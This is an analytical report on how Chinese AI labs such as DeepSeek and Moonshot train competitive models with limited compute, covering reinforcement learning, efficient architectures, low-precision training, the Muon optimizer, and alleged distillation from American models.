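The RL behind R1 used short problems, but much of today's RL trains agents, which may work for hours with a code editor, a web browser or other tools before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. For a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, writing 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. An agent task with 500,000 tokens takes at least fifty times as much compute, but the algorithm may still get only a single reward, the same amount of feedback as from a short problem.

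Checking also takes longer for software than for math. Comparing two numbers is instant, but testing a change to a large program can take many minutes, during which the chips may sit idle. DeepSeek gave this as the reason it used little RL on software engineering for R1, and as a result R1 improved less over V3 in that area. The score rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, the collection of real bugs.

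By 2026 DeepSeek had built the infrastructure it had previously lacked. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an agent can run commands without damaging anything. The platform logs each command and its result so that an interrupted task can resume without repeating steps. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, which Chinese companies can buy freely, so running them doesn't depend on scarce AI chips.

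The results are mixed. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in programming contests, where a program can check a short solution at once. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out longer tasks on a computer's command line, V4-Pro scored 67.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%. One would expect this pattern if labs with more compute have an advantage on tasks where feedback takes more compute to produce. But three months later Kimi K3 did very well on agent tasks and was weaker in difficult mathematics, which is much easier to check, so the compute needed for feedback clearly isn't the only thing that decides where Chinese models fall behind.

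### How DeepSeek-V4 merges its specialists

R1's training showed how hard it is to teach one model everything in sequence. After DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples, the model followed instructions better, but its AIME score dropped from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% and recovered only after further RL. For V4, DeepSeek trains separate specialist models and merges them at the end.

Each specialist starts from the same pre-trained base and covers one area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or following instructions. DeepSeek first trains it on good examples from that area and then applies GRPO. By changing the penalty for long answers, DeepSeek also trains specialists for different amounts of reasoning. The specialists don't have to exchange anything while they train, so a lab could train them one after another or on separate groups of chips. That should suit a company whose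 chips aren't all in one place, although DeepSeek doesn't give this as its reason for training specialists separately.

More than ten specialists then become teachers for a single student model, in a process called on-policy distillation. Distillation normally means training one model on another's outputs, and it is controversial when the other model belongs to a rival. Here the teachers are DeepSeek's own, and the student practises on text that it wrote itself. At each token, a teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token. The training program then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

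difference = sum over all tokens of p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher assigns them 90% and 10%. The difference is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about 0.31. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student learns mainly from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the coding specialist on programming tasks.

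Distillation gives the student model far more information than RL does. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce only a single reward, while a teacher model provides a probability for every possible token at each of the 10,000 positions. The compute-intensive search for good solutions happens only once, in the specialist, and the student can learn the results with much less compute.

A teacher's probabilities take up a lot of storage because DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per probability, those for a million tokens of text would fill about 200 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller, and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. Some earlier systems saved effort by comparing only the token that the student had chosen, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable.

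V4's two sizes give an idea of how much pre-training this kind of post-training can replace. By the standard formula, V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, about a quarter as much as V4-Pro. At maximum reasoning, Flash scored 94.8% on a difficult mathematics contest from February 2026 and Pro scored 95.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, Flash scored 34.1% and Pro 57.9%. Long reasoning made up for Flash's smaller pre-training compute in contest mathematics, but it couldn't supply facts that Flash hadn't learned.

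## How Chinese labs get more out of each chip

Reasoning training doesn't explain how Chinese labs pre-train strong base models with so few chips. The usual explanation is that they are more efficient. A lab's efficiency is the compute it needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so if two labs build equally good models and one uses half as many FLOP, that lab is twice as efficient. A lab can also save chip time without saving FLOP, by keeping its chips busy:

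chip-hours = FLOP needed / FLOP each chip performs per hour

A model's low price is weak evidence that it runs efficiently. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the prices of a million output tokens around R1's release: $2.19 for R1, $10 for GPT-4o and $60 for o1-preview. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumes, the two models should need about the same compute to generate a token, but o1-preview's tokens cost six times as much. So much of the price gap between R1 and o1 was probably OpenAI's profit margin.

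A small training run isn't proof of efficiency either, because the result may be a weaker model, as V4-Flash is on factual knowledge.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these, lengthening the context window took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the famous figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. Chip-hours measure efficiency better than dollars do, because the same run would have cost about $11 million at $4 per chip-hour.

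The chip-hours are plausible. The pre-training formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a little below the 40% considered good. The run was cheap mainly because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek's chips ran unusually fast.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 11 times as many FLOP as training V3, yet V3 did better on DeepSeek's tests. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the five months between the two models account for a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of about 7 unexplained. But Meta chose not to use mixture-of-experts, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's lead over American labs in general. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude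 3.5 Sonnet, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute those models took.

The contrast looks larger in dollars. Taboga cites a Stanford estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B. That is 30 times V3's figure, but Llama used only 11 times the FLOP, so much of the difference probably comes from how people price chip time. The 2025 survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* compares V3's $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has published no breakdown for GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the two figures cover the same things.

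The figure is also part of a political dispute. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek of understating its costs by training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

### How investors read it

The $5.576 million figure had been public for about a month when share prices reacted, mainly between 24 and 27 January 2025. By then R1 had been out for a few days, and analyses and early usage data had circulated. Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9%. According to Taboga, investors reasoned that if a frontier-class model needed so little computing power, forecasts of chip demand were too high. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, so DeepSeek may not account for the whole fall.

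Demand for chips then grew, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% of that traffic to 23%, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. Cheaper tokens were only part of the reason, since reasoning models and agents also need many more tokens per task.

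When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, while Zhipu's fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17%. Investors seem to have viewed the model as new competition for other Chinese labs but not as a major threat to chip sales.

### Sparse experts save arithmetic

V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers. The router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%.

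The saving is smaller than that percentage suggests, because a sparse model is not as good as one that uses all its parameters every time. Moonshot measured the effect with small models before it trained Kimi K2. It kept eight experts active, varied the total number, and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same validation loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on). In *Kimi K2* (2025), models with a ratio of total to active experts of 48 needed 59% as much compute as models with a ratio of 8, and 87% as much as models with a ratio of 32. DeepSeek V3's ratio is 32, K2's is 48 and K3's, with 16 of 896 experts active, is 56. DeepSeek had most of the available gain by 2024, and later increases in the ratio have added less.

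Sparsity can also waste time. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others wait. Labs used to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but this can make the model worse. V3 instead has an adjustable bias for each expert, which the router adds to that expert's score when it chooses. After every step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a fixed amount. For K3, Moonshot directly calculates the biases that would have given every expert the same load. In an example from Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a router first splits eight tokens 4, 3, 1 and 0 among four experts, then gives each expert two after the correction.

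K3 sends each token to twice as many experts as K2 did, which would normally double the traffic between chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot avoids this by compressing each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expanding the combined result afterwards.

### Compressed attention saves memory

To write each token, a model uses the earlier ones through a process called attention. To avoid processing them all again, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in every layer. This attention memory, or KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up chip memory that could be used to serve other users.

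V3 stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs the details from it when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this saves up to 93.3% of the memory, enough to fit about 15 conversations in the space of one. Moonshot adopted the method for K2 and also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens. Keeping V3's 128 heads would have improved the loss by about 1% but required 83% more arithmetic per token at a length of 128,000 tokens.

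V4 also merges tokens. Some layers combine each small group into one entry, then use only the entries that a quick search finds most relevant to the current token. Other layers combine much larger groups and use every entry. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

At a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much attention memory as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The savings come when the model reads long documents or works through long agent tasks, including RL rollouts. On short texts, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro probably does more arithmetic per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. Its pre-training still took about three times as much compute as V3's.

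K3 gets a similar saving in a different way. In three layers out of four, it replaces the growing memory with one of fixed size, which it updates after each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 such layers in the published model and 24 that still draw on the whole text. This should cut attention memory by about three quarters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a reduction of up to 75% for Kimi Linear, the smaller model on which Moonshot tested the design. The saving is smaller in everyday use. SemiAnalysis points out that servers keep copies of the fixed-size memory from several points in a conversation, which take up memory but save the servers from reprocessing the conversation at the user's next message.

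### Shorter numbers save time and memory

8-bit numbers take half the space of the usual 16-bit numbers, and chips can multiply them twice as fast. But 8 bits allow only 256 different values, so one unusually large number can force the program to scale down all the others so far that they round to zero.

DeepSeek describes V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for a very large model. The company's training program gives each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. The program also works around a weakness of the H800 chip, which keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. This caused errors of up to 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. To limit these errors, the program moves the total after every 128 products to another part of the chip that adds with full precision. In trials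 on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

The doubling of speed is a theoretical maximum. V3's average of 340 trillion operations a second is only 17% of the H800's rated 8-bit speed. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts such as attention and the router in higher precision, and the chips also did work other than multiplication.

So far, 4-bit numbers save memory more than time. V4 stores its experts in 4 bits, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. K3 also stores its experts in 4 bits. If all 2.8 trillion of its parameters were stored that way, they would fit on 18 H100s instead of the 35 needed at 8 bits, but some parts of the model stay in higher precision.

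### Overlapping saves waiting

V3's experts were spread over chips in eight servers, and moving data between the chips took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into pieces so that a chip can compute one piece while the data for another is on its way. If all the data moves during computation, training takes about half as long as it would if the chips did one after the other. However, DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters.

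Data moved between H800 chips at 160 gigabytes a second within a server but at only 50 between servers, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once for each server and then used the faster links inside. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the small processors in each chip for moving data and wrote part of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

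For V4, DeepSeek divides the experts into waves and starts computing each wave as soon as its data arrives, so computation overlaps with data transfer. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as without overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as RL rollouts. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast a network has to be to keep up with the chips. In V4-Pro's expert layers, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations a second. The H800's links within a server could therefore support about 980 trillion operations a second, nearly three times the speed that V3's training reached. The links between servers could support about 300 trillion, slightly less than V3's training speed. Washington's 2022 limits on links between chips may therefore have mattered less than the ordinary network between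 servers.

### Muon saves training data

An optimizer is the rule that turns the corrections calculated in training into changes to the parameters. The standard one, AdamW, scales the correction for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the corrections for a whole table of parameters together. Those corrections are a sum of independent patterns of change, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon gives all the patterns about the same strength, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

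Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a simple calculation that pushes every strength towards 1. In V4's final rounds, a pattern with strength s gets the new strength:

2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 after one round, and a strength of 1 stays at 1.

In Moonshot's early tests, Muon did substantially better than AdamW with the same model size, data and compute. It also made training less stable. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens quickly passed 1,000, a level that often ruins a run. Moonshot's fix shrinks the parameters responsible whenever a score exceeds 100. With this fix, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss.

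*Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's success to circumstances that other labs may not share. Muon's extra calculations took little compute because K2 has many small experts, and the training software of the time happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, though newer versions do not.

### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain

The table shows how the designs developed from V3 to K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attention memory | Optimizer |
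|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | One compressed entry per token | AdamW |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion (3.1%) | One compressed entry per token | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | One entry for several tokens | Muon |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | Fixed size in three layers of four | Muon |

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's. According to Neurohive, this means K3's design reaches the same validation loss as K2's with about 40% of the FLOP. The figure reflects the combined effect of changes to the architecture, data and training settings, and Moonshot doesn't say how much each contributed.

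In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the work of early layers. K3's layers can draw directly on the results of earlier groups of layers. SemiAnalysis reports that, in a separate test, this change had the same effect as using 1.25 times as much compute. If the gains multiply, everything else together contributed a factor of 2.

Better data can account for part of such a gain. To train K2, Moonshot had a language model reword factual texts. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after training ten times on the original texts, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewordings.

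K3 came out a year after K2, so its 2.5-fold gain is slightly below the threefold yearly improvement assumed for the whole industry in the estimate of the lag. Validation loss also isn't the same as capability, and it doesn't capture better post-training. Still, a gain of that size would do more to keep Moonshot level with the industry trend than to offset a tenfold compute gap. Rather than use the gain to make training cheaper, Moonshot gave K3 three times as many active parameters as K2, in line with its view that open models need larger pre-training runs.

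### Does scarcity make labs efficient?

Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while American labs at first relied on having more. DeepSeek's engineering specifically for the H800 is the best evidence for this view. A lab with faster links and plenty of chips would have had less reason to limit how often each token moved between servers.

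Chinese labs have also risked large training runs on designs that nobody had proven at that scale. DeepSeek's first big 8-bit run occupied its cluster of 2,048 chips for nearly two months, and Moonshot trained a trillion-parameter model with an optimizer it knew was unstable. They may have taken these risks because they had too few chips for a safer design. But these are also young companies led by engineers, and they might have taken the same risks with more chips.

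South Korea's SK Telecom also worked with limited compute, building A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in about four months on a fixed compute budget. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) credits the model's efficient design to these constraints. Scarcity gave SK Telecom a reason to adopt efficient methods, but other labs had invented some of the most important ones. A.X K1 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, and its successor also follows Moonshot's finding about attention heads, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

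Labs with plenty of compute also have strong reasons to be efficient. A 10% saving would free 180,000 of OpenAI's 1.8 million B300 equivalents, more than the average leading Chinese developer has in total. A shortage of chips increases the pressure to find better methods but also limits the experiments a lab can run to find them.

Because these methods are published, labs elsewhere can use them too. The American lab Arcee cites Muon, K2 and Kimi Linear in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Muon itself came from outside the Chinese labs and was published by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024. Chip makers have also built some of what DeepSeek had to program by hand into their hardware. Newer chips support a standard 8-bit format that gives each block of 32 numbers its own scale, and *KOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that training with it is as accurate as 16-bit training.

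Under the earlier formula, the predicted lag would fall from 11 months to about 8 if Chinese labs doubled their efficiency, but only until American labs adopted the same method. A lasting increase in the pace of shared progress would also shorten the lag a little. If algorithms improved fivefold a year instead of threefold, the predicted lag would be about 9 months.

Some techniques favour labs with more chips and customers. A server has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether it uses them for one token or for hundreds, so it works best when each expert has many tokens to process at once. In K3 an average expert receives one token in 56. To give every expert 256 tokens, a server has to process more than 14,000 at once, which is easier with millions of users. K3 doesn't fit on a standard server with eight Nvidia B200s, and Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind K3, recommends running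 it on at least 64 connected chips.

Hardware-specific programming may also become less of an advantage for Chinese engineers, because AI models increasingly do it. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. The model cut the running time of one of K3's own kernels from 284 to 114 milliseconds. Any lab with a strong coding model can do the same, and American labs have more chips to run such models on.

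The efficiency of the leading American labs is largely unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the active parameters or training compute of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether their methods are similar to those of the Chinese labs or better. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 to show that DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta in 2024, but no comparable figures are public for the American models that K3 competes with.

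## Learning from rivals' models and published methods

A lab with few chips can save compute by using what better-equipped labs have already learned. It can copy an idea, such as reasoning training, once another lab has shown that it works. It can also train on answers from a rival's model, which American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of doing on a huge scale. Training on another model's answers is a form of distillation, which labs also use with their own models. OpenAI makes small models from its large ones this way, and DeepSeek used distillation to merge V4's specialist models.

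Training on a rival's outputs helps the follower much more than the leader, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It is therefore more likely to explain the short lag than methods both sides can adopt.

### Copying an idea that already works

Knowing that a method works helps other labs even without the details, because they can try to work out the details with little fear of failing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done so. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using little public information.

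A lab that copies a rival's method still has to work out the details. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research. Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a new method on the day it came out might need a three-month training run to use it, while the leader moved on. A method that affects only post-training can spread faster, which may be why DeepSeek had a trial reasoning model two months after OpenAI's.

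Because ideas also travel from Chinese labs to American ones, Epoch AI doubts that copying them can make up for a tenfold compute gap.

### Why written answers are enough

In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large American labs, distinguishes two ways to distil with permission. The student model can learn from the teacher model's internal activations, or only from its inputs and outputs. A lab that owns the teacher can use either method, but a customer of a rival's service usually sees only text.

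The text still carries information about the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher used them to pick each token. When a model trains on text, its error on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that token. Over many samples from the teacher, the average is:

average error = −sum over possible tokens of p(teacher) × ln(p(student))

The average error is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose again that the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. A student that gives them 60% and 40% has an average error of 0.55. The error falls to 0.33 at 90% and 10%, then rises to 0.35 at 95% and 5%. The samples don't include the teacher's probabilities, but about nine in ten use the first token, so the student can still learn them. This takes more text than training on the probabilities directly.

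Training on written solutions also means that the student model doesn't have to find them by trial and error. A model learns almost nothing from RL on problems that it nearly always fails, but a worked solution from a stronger model gives it thousands of correct steps to imitate. The lab can discard solutions with wrong answers before training.

Much of what a lab can learn from a rival's model depends on seeing the model's reasoning. Someone who learns only that 3,599 isn't prime can't tell how the model found the factors. American labs therefore hide most of their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that the hidden reasoning reveals information that the final answer leaves out and could help others reproduce the model's abilities. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection for agent tasks, because the customer's computer has to receive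 each command to run it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists other uses for a rival's model in training: writing new practice tasks, removing errors from training data and grading a student model's attempts. A student that copies perfect solutions gets no examples of recovering from its own mistakes. Grading makes up for this because the grader can judge text that the student wrote itself.

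### Distilling R1 into Qwen

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares their scores on the AIME mathematics contest, MATH (an easier set of contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
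| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1 in mathematics, but its pre-training took slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3's. It uses all 32 billion parameters for every token, and Alibaba had pre-trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula. The student with 14 billion parameters is a better example of saving compute. Its pre-training took less than half as much as V3's, though it trails R1 by 10 points on AIME and 12 on GPQA.

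The saving in post-training is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 32-billion-parameter student once on that many tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a twentieth of the earlier estimate for R1-Zero's RL.

In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also describe applying large-scale RL to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base without using R1's outputs. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than RL alone. But the comparison covers narrow, checkable skills, and DeepSeek fully controlled the stronger model.

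### How much compute it saves

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds that it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA. A lab that wants a generally capable model can't count on a reduction as large as the one for MATH.

Two broader examples suggest a several-fold saving from distillation. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound on the saving. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Short chats may hide the difference, since the mini models do much worse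 on some tests.

In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably doesn't close it. In the earlier model of the lag, a threefold saving in compute would cut the predicted lag from 11 months to about 6, and a fivefold saving would cut it to 3. A threefold saving could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the predicted lag and the observed five months.

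That doesn't prove distillation is the explanation. If Chinese labs had also been twice as efficient as American ones, the expected lag with both savings would be only two and a half months. At least one of the savings must be smaller, or some disadvantage, such as less advanced algorithms, must offset them.

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation directly, according to CNAS, because researchers would have to train a Chinese lab's model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the lab's base model nor its data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that software skills are easier to distil, or that the labs put their limited compute into what customers pay for.

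### The accusations

American accusations began with R1 and became more specific, and much larger, during 2026.

- **January 2025:** OpenAI opens an investigation with Microsoft shortly after R1's release, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.
- **12 February 2026:** OpenAI sends American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Google discloses a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but doesn't say who was behind it.
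- **23 February 2026:** In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributes more than 16 million unauthorized exchanges with Claude to three labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.
- **23 April 2026:** The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accuses foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. A State Department cable then names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.
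- **July 2026:** Kimi K3 attracts accusations as soon as it is out, as Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* recounts.
- **8 September 2026:** The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.
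- **10 September 2026:** Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on the replies.
- **30 September 2026:** OpenAI announces that it has stopped a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It links part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

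According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted its reasoning and used Claude to grade answers for RL. Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within a day.

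Most of these accusations concern broken terms of service rather than proven crimes. Distillation itself isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

### The replies

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September charge, the foreign ministry said China's progress in AI came from its own scientific and technological work.

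Chinese officials were less absolute in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a meeting in Chengdu in July at which American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitment. Beijing also promotes distillation at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies included it in a policy package for using AI in manufacturing, though Reuters found no official instruction to distil American models.

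The companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the 151 million exchanges. DeepSeek gave the most detailed answer in its R1 paper, which came out before most of the accusations. It acknowledged the OpenAI answers in V3's training data but said it hadn't deliberately added any in the final phase of pre-training. That doesn't address the later claims about Claude.

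### What is public and what rests on the accusers' word

Chinese researchers have published some of their work using outputs from American models. The Reuters investigation covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. An April 2025 paper from Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice is common in China, but they involve little data and mostly small or experimental models.

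The public has to rely mainly on American companies for information about the large campaigns, and these companies compete with the labs they accuse. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't released the logs. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Some support comes from outside the companies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight academic and independent researchers published findings in August that suggested Moonshot might have obtained American models' hidden reasoning and also implicated GLM-5.2.

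At least some of these labs probably collected large quantities of Claude's outputs. Several American companies report similar activity, and Anthropic names specific companies, volumes and dates. It is far less certain how much the outputs improved any particular Chinese model.

MiniMax appears to have collected far more data than DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's part at perhaps 100 billion, about 25 times what it takes to distil R1. That would be enough to improve post-training considerably. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. They could have helped with a specific skill or with grading but can't account for much of V4, which DeepSeek pre-trained on 33 trillion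 tokens.

At the same rates, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a meaningful amount even for pre-training. But the exchanges may have been much shorter, and in long agent tasks much of the count can be the same context sent repeatedly. The agencies mention only billions of tokens for all six companies combined, so they either counted differently or left out most of what Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

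The agencies nevertheless treat distillation as the core of the companies' model development, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

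CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show how much, since even a small improvement could justify the effort when the alternative is to use scarce chips. Anthropic also uses the accusations to defend export controls, arguing that the Chinese labs' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. The company has long supported such controls, so this argument deserves more caution than its count of exchanges.

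### What distillation can't supply

Small student models lose some of their teacher's breadth. The weakest Qwen student in the table solves 84% of the MATH problems but only 34% of the GPQA questions, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use, because labs choose what to distil with those tests in mind. This could be one reason Chinese models trail by more on private tests than on public ones, although training for public tests without distillation would have the same effect.

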